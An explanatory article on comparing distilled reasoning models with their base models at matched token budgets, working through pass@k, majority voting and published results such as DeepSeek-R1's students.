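# Comparing a distilled reasoning model with its base model at equal inference compute

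## Why a longer answer confuses the comparison

Reasoning distillation trains a small language model on the output of a stronger one, called the teacher. The teacher answers many problems, and before each final answer it writes a reasoning trace, a long record of its attempts, checks and corrections. Developers then fine-tune the small model on these traces until it writes in the same way about new problems. The small model is called the base model before this fine-tuning and the student after it.

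Some base models are raw pretrained checkpoints, trained only to continue text, while others are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further on requests and replies. A raw checkpoint may be able to solve a problem but still lose the mark because it does not present its answer in the form the grader expects. A score for "the base model" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind was tested.

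The best-known students come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 800,000 samples generated with their reasoning model R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school pupils. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's general-purpose chat model, scored 9.3%.

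Students of this kind also write much longer answers. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the compute an answer requires grows with the number of tokens. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) puts reasoning traces at 5 to 20 times the length of answers from instruction fine-tuning (IFT), which is training on short, direct answers. DeepSeek's own figures for the teacher, R1, fall in that range. On a collection of competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, about 12 times the 711 tokens GPT-4o wrote.

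The student has different weights from its base model and also generates more tokens per problem. If one student answer beats one base answer, either difference could be the cause, and the usual results table doesn't separate their effects. The base model might also have done better with the same number of tokens.

### Splitting the gain

The token budget T is the number of tokens a model may use on one problem, summed over all its samples, where a sample is one complete answer drawn at random from the model. A_S(T) and A_B(T) are the accuracies of the student and the base model at that budget, and L_S and L_B are the mean lengths of their answers when generated without intervention. The token ratio r = L_S / L_B is roughly the number of base model samples that use as many tokens as one student answer.

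The gain that papers usually report is

A_S(L_S) − A_B(L_B)

Adding and subtracting A_B(L_S), the accuracy of the base model at the student's budget, gives

A_S(L_S) − A_B(L_B) = [A_S(L_S) − A_B(L_S)] + [A_B(L_S) − A_B(L_B)]

The first bracket is the gain at equal budget. The second is the base model's gain from the extra tokens alone, with no new training. The identity is arithmetic and holds for any numbers. The remaining task is to measure A_B(L_S) by running the base model at the student's budget. An experiment that does so is a token-matched comparison.

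Suppose a base model gets 40% of a test right with 500 tokens per answer, and its student gets 64% right with 5,000, so r is 10 and the reported gain is 24 points. Suppose also that the base model reaches 51% when it writes ten answers to each problem and the most frequent one is used. The gain at equal budget is then 64 − 51 = 13 points, and the other 11 points are what the base model gains from extra tokens without any distillation. If the ten answers had instead brought the base model to 67%, the equal-budget gain would have been −3 points. The usual table would still show the student 24 points ahead, but someone with a budget of 5,000 tokens per problem would get better results from the base model.

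One could also match the two models at the short budget and cut the student off after 500 tokens, before most of its traces reach an answer. If the student then scores 12%, the equal-budget difference is −28 points, and the tokens from 500 to 5,000 raise its score by 52 points. These two figures also add up to 24. The short-budget split suits a user who is limited to short answers. To test whether the training achieved anything that sampling could not, one has to compare the models at L_S, where the student can finish.

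Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) argued in *Reasoning in Token Economies* for plotting accuracy against budget this way, and preferred to measure the budget in tokens rather than money or number of queries. The Pareto frontier on such a plot consists of the configurations that no other configuration beats on accuracy with the same budget or less. It can include both the base model at 500 tokens and the distilled model at 5,000.

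### What the base model does with its tokens

A_B(T) depends on how the base model uses its T tokens, which the notation doesn't specify. The three common rules for using them differ in how much information they take from outside the model.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, has the fewest requirements. The experimenter draws several samples from the model and returns the most frequent final answer, which requires only a way to tell when two answers are the same. Voting helps when the right answer is already the most common one, and can lower accuracy otherwise. In the simple model of Wang and colleagues, it helps when a single sample is right more than half the time.

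In best-of-n, the experimenter draws n samples from a model, ranks them with a scoring model or a test, and takes the top one as the answer. The ranking uses knowledge from outside the sampled model. A scoring model has had its own training, perhaps on far more data than the distilled model saw, and running it also takes compute. If best-of-n raises a base model to the distilled model's level, part of the improvement comes from the scorer.

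Oracle selection uses the answer key to choose among the samples, so a problem counts as solved if any sample is correct. This isn't possible in practice, when the answers are unknown, but it gives an upper bound on the score of any rule that returns one of the samples.

Suppose the base model in the invented case writes ten answers to a problem whose solution is 27. Five of the answers are 18, two are 27, and three are other numbers that occur once each. Majority voting returns 18 and fails. Best-of-ten succeeds if the scorer ranks one of the two correct answers first, and oracle selection succeeds because at least one of the ten answers is correct.

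Accuracy under oracle selection has a standard name, pass@k: the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. With k = 1 it is the mean accuracy of single samples, pass@1. To estimate pass@3 from ten samples one could look at the first three and ignore the rest, but the result would hang on their order. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the estimator that most later work uses. With n samples of which c are correct, it is

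pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct one. For the problem above, n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three samples and C(8, 3) = 56 ways to pick three wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 0.533. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

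The formula with combinations gives an unbiased estimate because any given set of k independent samples fails with probability exactly (1 − p)^k, and the formula averages over all such sets. Using the observed single-sample accuracy, 0.2, as p instead gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.488, which is too low. This shortcut gives too low a figure on average whenever k is above 1, because (1 − p)^k curves upward in p, so random errors in the estimate of p inflate the average failure rate. The difference matters because evaluators draw very different numbers of samples. *PythonSaga* (2024) cites the developers of the code model StarCoder, who drew 200 per problem from open models and 20 from models behind a paid interface. A biased estimator would be off by different amounts for the two groups.

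A token-matched comparison uses the base model's pass@k with k set to about r, the number of base answers that take as many tokens as one student answer. In the invented case r is ten, so the base model's pass@10 is the highest accuracy that any rule for selecting among its answers could reach with the same tokens. If the student's accuracy with a single answer is higher than that, it also beats majority voting and best-of-n with any scorer. If its accuracy is lower, the student may still beat every selection rule that a user could apply without the answer key.

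Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use pass@k to find the limit of what a model can solve, and say they do not intend it as a measure of practical use. Pass@k could overstate that limit, because over many samples a faulty derivation can reach the right number. To check for this, they read the derivations by hand for the grade-school problems that their models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had answered 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one sound derivation. On the hardest AIME problems, it had done so for 5 out of 6. Lucky guesses therefore accounted for little of the score on these problems.

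The gap between a model's single-attempt accuracy and its oracle accuracy, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, can still be larger than the whole gain from training. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) reports an example from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them token by token, instead of supplying traces to imitate. Before distillation, a 4-billion-parameter model that had already learned the format of long reasoning got 53.2% of single attempts right, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, and solved 76.8% of the problems at least once in 32 or 48 attempts. After distillation, it got 65.1% of single attempts right. In all 27 combinations of training route, model size and benchmark, the student's single-attempt accuracy stayed below the share of problems its starting model could solve in many attempts. This doesn't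 show that distillation failed, because the budgets were far from equal: the starting model had dozens of attempts to the student's one, and the answer key selected the correct ones.

The base model can also use its tokens for one longer answer. Budget forcing is a crude way to do this, in which the experimenter appends a word such as "Wait" when the model tries to stop, or cuts the trace off once it is long enough. This gives the model no outside information about the answer, but it assumes that the model can make use of the extra tokens.

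### The results table in the DeepSeek-R1 report

Using these terms, we can now ask which part of the gain by DeepSeek's students the published table establishes. The main columns of the January 2025 version are below, in percent. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | MATH-500, pass@1 | GPQA Diamond, pass@1 | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 |
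|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 26.7 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 63.6 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 60.0 | 90.6 | 54.5 | 41.9 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
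| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

The table lists the students alongside two general chat models, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two models that reason at length, OpenAI's o1-mini and the Qwen team's QwQ-32B-Preview. It has no rows for the six base models. *DeepSeek-R1* claims in its conclusion that the students significantly outperform instruction-tuned models from the same underlying checkpoints, but the table contains no scores to support this. A later version of the report drops o1-mini and QwQ from the table and adds no base models.

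The table has no column for length either. The evaluation set-up caps each of the student's answers at 32,768 tokens but doesn't give their usual length. Of the three accuracies in the split, the table therefore gives only A_S(L_S). It lacks both of the base model's scores and the two lengths needed to set the budget.

A second, smaller table comes closest to a control because both models in the comparison started from the same weights. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B, the pretrained checkpoint behind the 32B student, with reinforcement learning and no teacher. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the student scored 72.6%. But this compares two kinds of training. The table doesn't show how the original checkpoint would have scored with more samples, and it also lacks token counts.

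Other researchers have since supplied counterparts for the missing rows. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) pairs each of the six students with an instruction-tuned checkpoint of the same family and size, because comparing against a raw checkpoint would mix the effect of learning to reason with that of learning to follow instructions. The reasoning is sensible, but it means a student is not always compared with its own base model. The 70B student's partner, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, is its actual base model, while the 32B student's partner, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was trained separately from the same raw checkpoint.

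DeepSeek addressed the objection about tokens in an appendix to the later version of its report, arguing that majority voting fails to close the gap between ordinary chat models and reasoning models even at equal token counts. On the 2024 competition problems, voting over 16 samples barely improved GPT-4o's score of 24.7%, while R1 solved 61.8%. Sixteen answers of 711 tokens come to about 11,400 tokens, more than R1's 8,793, so GPT-4o had the larger budget in this test. DeepSeek's explanation is that independent samples cannot build on one another, and a model that never backtracks repeats its mistakes.

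The main table is also good evidence that voting does little for GPT-4o on hard mathematics. GPT-4o reached 13.4% on AIME by voting over 64 answers, while the 7B student reached 55.5% with one. If GPT-4o's AIME answers were about as long as those on the other competition problems, 64 of them would take about 45,500 tokens, which is more than the cap on a single student answer. But GPT-4o is not the base model of any student in the table, and voting helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet more, with a gain of 10.7 points from 64 samples compared with 4.1 for GPT-4o. The gain for a Qwen or Llama checkpoint would have to be measured on that checkpoint.

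## Prompting methods that lost their lead to majority voting

The same problem came up earlier with prompting methods, which change how the experimenter questions a model but not the model's weights. A method might have the model plan before answering, criticise its own answer, or debate with copies of itself. Many of these methods beat a plain prompt in published tables, but they also used several times as many tokens.

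In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang and colleagues gave the plain prompt the same budget as the other prompting methods and spent it on majority voting. They tested ordinary chat models, mostly from 2023. Their study is a precedent for comparing methods at equal budget, though it does not concern distillation. Their case is simpler than distillation because both sides use the same weights, so any lead that remains at equal budget must come from the prompting method.

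### Debate, Reflexion and voting at the same budget

Wang and colleagues considered three measures of the budget:

- **Queries:** the number of answers requested from the model.
- **Tokens:** n_I + n_O, where n_I is the number of tokens the model reads and n_O the number it writes.
- **Money:** α₁n_I + α₂n_O, where α₁ and α₂ are the provider's prices for reading and writing.

They preferred to measure compute in tokens because a single query can contain any amount of work. To show this, they built a method that packs several answers into each query and ran it on competition mathematics with GPT-3.5. The method seemed to beat majority voting when they measured compute in queries, but it never did when they measured it in tokens.

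The main experiment allowed at most 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. For majority voting, the model answered each question 20 times with a step-by-step prompt. In multi-agent debate, copies of the model answer, read one another's answers and answer again, so six copies use 18 queries over three rounds. In Reflexion, the model answers, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again, so ten answers with nine reflections between them use 19 queries.

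Wang and colleagues tested these methods on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models, using 100 questions from each of five datasets. At equal budget, voting generally scored highest on four of them: grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, university-level theorems and common sense. On the fifth, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, voting did about as well as the other two methods. Reflexion scored lowest of the three. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the consistent pattern across datasets and models is better evidence than any single difference in scores.

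Plan and Solve, one of three lighter methods also tested, prompts the model for a plan first. It beat the plain prompt on HotpotQA when both used voting, so the prompt can still matter at equal budget.

Debate and voting are identical for the first six queries, when six copies of the model answer independently. After that, the copies read each other's answers before responding, which uses extra tokens, and accuracy rises more slowly than with fresh samples. Wang and colleagues found that the answers also became less varied from round to round. They suggest that the copies converge on the same wrong answer.

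Reflexion has a different weakness in that it needs a judge to decide when an answer is good enough to stop. When answers were checked against the answer key, Reflexion beat voting by a large margin, but that is a form of oracle selection. When GPT-4 was the judge, Reflexion fell behind voting. GPT-4 was lenient, accepting 99.2% of correct answers on the grade-school problems but rejecting only 15.6% of wrong ones.

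The clearest win over voting came from tree-of-thoughts, in which the model proposes partial solutions, rates them and continues only the promising ones. The test was Game of 24, a puzzle where the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With GPT-4, tree-of-thoughts solved 74% of the puzzles when it kept five partial solutions at each step, while a vote over 100 ordinary answers solved 17%. Even an oracle that picked a correct answer whenever one existed solved only 56%, so no way of choosing among those 100 answers could have matched tree-of-thoughts. When Wang and colleagues replaced the ratings with random choices, the score fell to zero.

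The evidence for GPT-3.5 is less clear. The study's text reports that voting beat tree-of-thoughts by a considerable margin, but its table shows 25% for tree-of-thoughts and 4% for voting. In the table, ordinary sampling beats tree-of-thoughts only under oracle selection, by 46% to 35%.

### When the right answer wins the vote

In the simple model of Wang and colleagues, the threshold for voting is one half because there are only two possible answers. If each independent sample is right with probability p, the share of correct samples approaches p as the number of samples grows, so the vote converges to the right answer when p is above 0.5 and to the wrong one when p is below it. Convergence is slower the closer p is to 0.5.

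Most problems have many possible answers, so the right one can win with less than half the votes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* that, as the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the right answer if it is the single most probable one. If another answer is more probable, the chance of a correct vote goes to zero.

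Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, turn this condition into a threshold. Let c be the share of wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. That answer has probability (1 − p)c, so the right answer wins in the long run if p > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

p > c / (1 + c)

With two possible answers, c is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The more the errors scatter, the lower it falls.

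Majority voting can succeed on one problem and fail on another even when a single sample is right with probability 0.3 on both. In an example from Liu and colleagues, four wrong answers have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The most common wrong answer's share of the errors, c, is 0.2/0.7 = 0.29, which puts the threshold for single-sample accuracy at 0.22, so the right answer wins. In an invented second case, one wrong answer has probability 0.6 and another 0.1. Here c is 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and the threshold is 0.46, so the right answer loses.

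Three samples are few enough to work out by hand. The right answer wins outright if it appears at least twice, which has probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216 on both problems. If it appears once and the other two samples disagree with each other, there is a three-way tie, and a random choice picks the right answer a third of the time. The chance of such a tie depends on how the errors are spread:

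- **Scattered errors:** two wrong samples agree with probability 3 × 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.13. The tie has probability 3 × 0.3 × (0.7² − 0.13) = 0.324, and a third of that is 0.108. The vote is right with probability 0.216 + 0.108 = 0.324.
- **Common error:** two wrong samples agree with probability 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.37. The tie has probability 3 × 0.3 × (0.7² − 0.37) = 0.108, and a third of that is 0.036. The vote is right with probability 0.216 + 0.036 = 0.252.

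The table continues the calculation for larger votes. The entries are the chance, in percent, that the vote is right.

| Samples | Scattered errors | Common error | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 32.4 | 25.2 | 28.8 |
| 5 | 36.6 | 22.0 | 29.3 |
| 100 | about 84 | below 0.1 | about 42 |
| No limit | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The row for 100 samples uses a normal approximation. If the right answer has probability p and a wrong answer has probability q, the right answer's lead after n samples has mean n(p − q) and variance n[p + q − (p − q)²]. Against the common error, the right answer is on average 30 votes behind, with a standard deviation of 9, so it almost never wins. Against each of the three most likely scattered errors, it is on average 10 votes ahead, with a standard deviation of 7, so one of them occasionally gets more votes.

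With enough votes, majority voting gets nearly every problem either always right or always wrong, so average accuracy on a benchmark levels off at the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most frequent one. Liu and colleagues estimated this ceiling for several models over six benchmarks. With a step-by-step prompt, the right answer was the most frequent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 88.1% of questions and tied for first on another 0.2%, which puts the ceiling at 88.2%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ceiling was 71.3%.

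Nguyen and colleagues use the correlation between samples to describe the diminishing return from additional votes. If one sample gets a problem wrong, the problem is probably hard and the next sample is likely to fail too. When each pair of votes has correlation ρ, n votes are worth n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.25, nine votes are worth three independent ones, and the upper limit is four.

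The spread of errors also explains how a prompting method can lose an early lead. Step-back prompting has the model state the relevant principles before answering. Liu and colleagues give a grade-school problem on which it produced the right answer with probability 0.64 and one wrong answer with probability 0.35. The plain step-by-step prompt was right with probability 0.60, but its errors were split evenly between two wrong answers. Step-back prompting still led with three votes, by 70.9% to 69.6%, but trailed with five, by 75.7% to 76.9%. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared eight prompting methods on six chat models at equal cost. Some elaborate methods led at small budgets, but on average across the benchmarks, the plain prompt with voting overtook them on every model as the budget grew.

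### The same test with reasoning models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) repeated the debate test on 23 open models, including DeepSeek's distilled 14B and 32B models. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the result was compared with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Averaged over four tasks, a single answer scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Debate and voting were statistically indistinguishable on three tasks, and voting led by 2.3 points on the fourth, common-sense questions. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the copies repeatedly reread one another's answers.

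Debate at first trailed majority voting by 1.84 points in a comparison with matched sampling settings. Five models with long reasoning traces had filled their context windows, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, and returned empty answers that the grader marked wrong. When Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected tests with a larger window, the gap shrank to 0.06 points. The same error can affect a comparison between a base model and its distilled student, since the student writes longer traces and reaches the limit first.

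Other recent results mostly agree. Nguyen and colleagues found that voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, with the largest gaps when the token limit was tight. Their rules deduct the text a copy of the model reads from its room to reason, which by design puts debate at a disadvantage. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average lead for debate over voting, with many wins and losses that largely cancel out.

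A reasoning model can also use its whole budget on one long trace. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single trace with debate on questions that require several facts. With 500 thinking tokens, DeepSeek's distilled 70B model scored 42.7% with a single trace and 39.2% with debate on one dataset, and 38.3% with a single trace and 32.0% with debate on another. Tran and Kiela did not test majority voting.

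*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared one long trace with a vote over several shorter ones, with mixed results. With 24,000 thinking tokens, DeepSeek's 8B student scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 with one trace and 36.7% with a vote over three. On AIME 2025, it scored 33.3% with one trace and 46.7% with the vote. The newer Qwen3-8B scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 with a single trace and 80.0% when a further call read three answers and wrote a final one. These differences are weak evidence, because one AIME 2024 problem is worth 3.3 points and the stated budgets were minimum lengths, so the models may have used more tokens than stated.

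### What a base model can gain from voting

Majority voting with the base model is hard for a distilled student to beat on problems that the base model often gets right. If the right answer is already the base model's most frequent one, extra samples make its majority vote more reliable without any training, which leaves the student little room to do better.

Voting is a weak baseline on problems the base model rarely solves. Suppose a single sample is right with probability 0.05. By the threshold above, the right answer wins in the long run only if no wrong answer accounts for more than 1 in 19 of the errors. Ten samples include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40 (pass@10), but the vote will usually discard it. A student that beats the vote on these problems may only be giving the right answer more often, when the base model could already produce it.

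Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, tested one such pair on mathematics and science questions: DeepSeek's 70B student and its instruction-tuned base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The base model was competitive only at very small inference budgets and scored below the student even with 256 samples per question. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* credits the advantage of reasoning models to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek made this student by fine-tuning the base model on R1's traces. The experiment did not use a separately trained scoring model, which might have selected correct answers that majority voting rejected.

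## A 32B model trained on 920 traces, recalculated at equal tokens

Oracle selection, which uses the answer key to choose among a base model's answers, helps the base model more than voting or any scoring model could. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports enough figures on another student and its base model to calculate an upper limit on how well the base model could do with oracle selection at equal tokens.

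Hu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model DeepSeek used for its own 32B student. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had DeepSeek-R1 answer each one once. R1 got 85.4% right. They kept the wrong answers too, so about 134 of the traces end in an incorrect result. They then fine-tuned the base model for five passes over all 920 traces.

The experiment tested whether such a simple recipe could beat zero-RL, which is reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. It did not use the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, because such models have typically been through reinforcement learning already.

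### Scores and lengths

Three of the five tests are school mathematics contests with 30 problems each: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the February 2025 round of HMMT (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament). The scores below are mean single-answer accuracies in percent, over 32 runs for the contests and eight for the other two tests. The last column gives the token ratio r, calculated from the published lengths.

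| Test | Student, score | Student, mean tokens | Base, score | Base, mean tokens | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.2 | 13,975 | 16.8 | 1,148 | 12.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 15,034 | 8.3 | 1,088 | 13.8 |
| HMMT | 34.6 | 16,609 | 1.9 | 969 | 17.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.0 | 10,237 | 34.9 | 565 | 18.1 |
| MATH-500 | 93.8 | 4,239 | 70.1 | 603 | 7.0 |

The student scored 24 to 44 points higher than the base model and wrote 7 to 18 times as many tokens. Both models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, but the base model usually stopped after about a thousand on the contest problems, so the limit did not keep its answers short.

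Hu and colleagues did not run a token-matched comparison, but they reported pass@8 for the three contests, estimated from 40 answers per problem. On AIME 2024, pass@8 was 46.9% for the base model and 82.7% for the student. The corresponding figures were 27.9% and 74.7% on AIME 2025, and 10.0% and 65.0% on HMMT.

At pass@8, both models give eight answers per problem, but on AIME 2024 the student uses about 111,800 tokens and the base model about 9,200. Comparing the base model's eight answers with one student answer, which takes 13,975 tokens, is more informative. The base model then scores 46.9%, counting a problem as solved if any of its eight answers matches the answer key, while the student scores 61.2% with its single answer. The base model still has a third of its token budget left on AIME 2024 and more than half on HMMT.

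### How far the remaining tokens could take the base model

The following calculation uses only the paper's scores and lengths, but the paper does not include it. It first converts the token budget into a number of samples. One student answer uses as many tokens as 12.2 base-model answers on AIME 2024, 13.8 on AIME 2025 and 17.1 on HMMT. Rounding up, which favours the base model, gives 13, 14 and 18 samples.

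The second step uses the fact that each extra sample adds less to pass@k than the one before. Pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the problems, where p is the model's accuracy on a single attempt, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. One more attempt helps only if it is right and the first k were all wrong, which has probability

p(1 − p)^k

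The gain in pass@k from one more sample shrinks as k grows, both on each problem and on average over the problems. Each sample after the eighth therefore adds no more than the average gain per sample between the first and the eighth. A straight line through pass@1 and pass@8 thus gives an upper bound on pass@k for k above 8.

On AIME 2024, seven extra samples raised the base model's score from 16.8% to 46.9%, an average gain of 4.3 points per sample. Five more at that rate would raise it to 46.9 + 5 × 4.3 = 68.4%. On AIME 2025, the average gain is 2.8 points, so six more samples would give 27.9 + 6 × 2.8 = 44.7%. On HMMT, the average gain is 1.16 points, so ten more samples would give 10.0 + 10 × 1.16 = 21.6%.

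The student's single answer scores 5 points above the ceiling on AIME 2025 and 13 points above it on HMMT. On those two tests, the base model scores lower at equal tokens even when its best answer is chosen using the answer key. On AIME 2024, the ceiling is 7 points above the student's score, so the straight line doesn't show which model scores higher at equal tokens.

### A tighter ceiling for AIME 2024

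A straight line is generous to the base model, because it ignores how few unsolved problems are left to gain from. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, give a tighter bound that works with R(k), the share of problems still unsolved after k samples, which equals 1 − pass@k. If R(n) is known for some n, then for any larger k

R(k) ≥ R(n)^(k/n)

With n = 8, this lowers the three ceilings to about 64%, 44% and 21%.

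The base model's pass@1 lowers them further. Between the first and the eighth sample on AIME 2024, the unsolved share fell from 0.832 to 0.531, which means that each extra sample removed 6.2% of the remaining failures on average. Later samples can't remove a larger fraction than that, since the easier problems tend to be solved first and the failures that remain are increasingly on hard ones. In symbols,

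R(k) ≥ R(8) × [R(8) / R(1)]^((k − 8)/7)

For 13 samples, the right-hand side is 0.531 × (0.531/0.832)^(5/7) = 0.385, so pass@13 is at most 61.5%. The table gives the results for all three contests, in percent.

| Test | Base samples | Straight-line ceiling | Tighter ceiling | Student, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13 | 68.4 | 61.5 | 61.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 14 | 44.7 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
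| HMMT | 18 | 21.6 | 20.4 | 34.6 |

On AIME 2024, the tighter ceiling is level with the student's score. Thirteen base answers take about 14,900 tokens, slightly over the student's 13,975. Twelve fit within that budget and give a ceiling of 58.9%, 2.3 points below the student's score. That gap is less than one problem out of 30, and the calculation uses estimated figures, so the student's lead over the ceiling on this test is uncertain.

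The base model would reach the 58.9% ceiling on pass@12 only if it solved 11% of the problems every time and each of the others with a probability of 6.2%, which would be an odd distribution. At the opposite extreme, it would solve 49% of the problems with a probability of 35% each and never solve the rest. Both distributions match the published pass@1 of 16.8% and pass@8 of 46.9%, but the second gives a pass@12 of only 48.2%. Every other distribution that matches the published figures gives a pass@12 between 48.2% and 58.9%.

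A common rule of thumb is that pass@k rises by the same amount each time the number of samples doubles, which puts the estimate near the middle of that range. Three doublings took the base model from 16.8% to 46.9%, or 10.0 points per doubling. Going from 8 to 12 samples is 0.585 of a doubling, so the estimate for 12 samples is 46.9 + 0.585 × 10.0 = 52.8%. If that is about right, the student leads by about 8 points on AIME 2024, even when the answer key is used to pick a correct answer from the base model's samples.

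The rule is only a guess, however. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports pass@k on AIME problems for several other models. One of them gained between 4.7 and 4.9 points with every doubling up to 16 samples, which fits the rule. Another gained 0.3 points from the first doubling and 2.0 from the last, from 32 to 64 samples. The rule also fails on HMMT. It puts the base model's pass@18 at 13.2%, but the published pass@1 and pass@8 imply that it is at least 13.9%.

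The raw data would make this estimation unnecessary. Singh and Singh explain that n samples per problem are enough to compute pass@k directly for any k up to n, and that only larger values of k require assumptions about how hard the problems are for the model. Hu and colleagues drew 40 samples per problem, so their records of right and wrong answers would give the base model's pass@12, pass@14 and pass@18 without extrapolation.

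### What remains of the gain

The ceilings limit how much of the reported gain extra samples could explain. On AIME 2025, the student scored 41.7 points higher than the base model. Extra samples could have raised the base model's score by at most 33.0 points, from 8.3% to 41.3%, which leaves a gain of at least 8.7 points at equal budget. On HMMT, the reported gain is 32.7 points. Extra samples account for at most 18.5 of those, which leaves at least 14.2.

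By the tighter ceiling, the base model would need at least 19 answers on AIME 2025 to match the student, even if the answer key were used to pick among them. That comes to about 20,700 tokens, over a third more than the student used. On HMMT, it would need at least 34 answers, or about 32,900 tokens, nearly twice as many as the student used.

These limits don't apply to a base model that uses its token budget for one longer answer, in which it could check and revise its work.

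The paper gives no pass@8 for GPQA Diamond or MATH-500, so the same calculation is impossible there. On GPQA, it would also mean little, because each question has four options and 18 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time. On MATH-500, the student's lead is the most vulnerable of the five to voting, because the base model already gets 70.1% of single answers right and the budget allows seven answers per problem. On many of the problems the base model sometimes misses, the right answer is probably still its most frequent one, and a vote would then recover part of the 23.7-point gain. The paper doesn't report enough to estimate how much.

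### Voting instead of the answer key

A user has no answer key for picking out correct answers, so the base model's accuracy in practice would be below the ceilings. On HMMT, fewer than 2% of its answers are correct on average, so the correct answer can win a vote on only a handful of problems. Hu and colleagues did not test voting, but results for related models give some idea of how much it might add.

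The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives AIME 2024 results for a family of models specialised in mathematics. The largest, an instruction-tuned model with 72 billion parameters, solved 9 of the 30 problems with one answer and the same number with a vote over 64 answers. It solved 13 when a separately trained scoring model chose among 64 answers. The model therefore produced correct answers that the vote did not select on at least four problems.

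Voting did much more for the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family when it could use tools in its reasoning. It solved 6 problems with one answer and 13 with a vote over 64, and the scoring model raised that to 21. A vote can evidently help on AIME if the samples are good enough. But both models had far more mathematical training than the raw 32B checkpoint, and 64 samples are about five times as many as the checkpoint could generate at equal budget on AIME 2024. The 8-point lead estimated from the rule of thumb therefore probably understates the student's lead over a vote.

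### Models trained from the same checkpoint without a teacher

Hu and colleagues compared their student with three zero-RL models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-32B. One of them, SimpleRL-32B, scored 27.3% on AIME 2024, 10.5 points above the base model. It used 1,182 tokens per answer, compared with 1,148 for the base model, so its gain needs no correction for length.

With eight samples and the answer key to pick out a correct one, though, SimpleRL-32B's lead over the base model shrinks to 48.7% against 46.9%, and on HMMT it falls slightly behind, at 9.3% against 10.0%. The training seems to have made the model more likely to give correct answers that the base model could already find in eight attempts. By contrast, the student's single-answer accuracy is higher than the base model's pass@k at the same budget, at least on AIME 2025 and HMMT.

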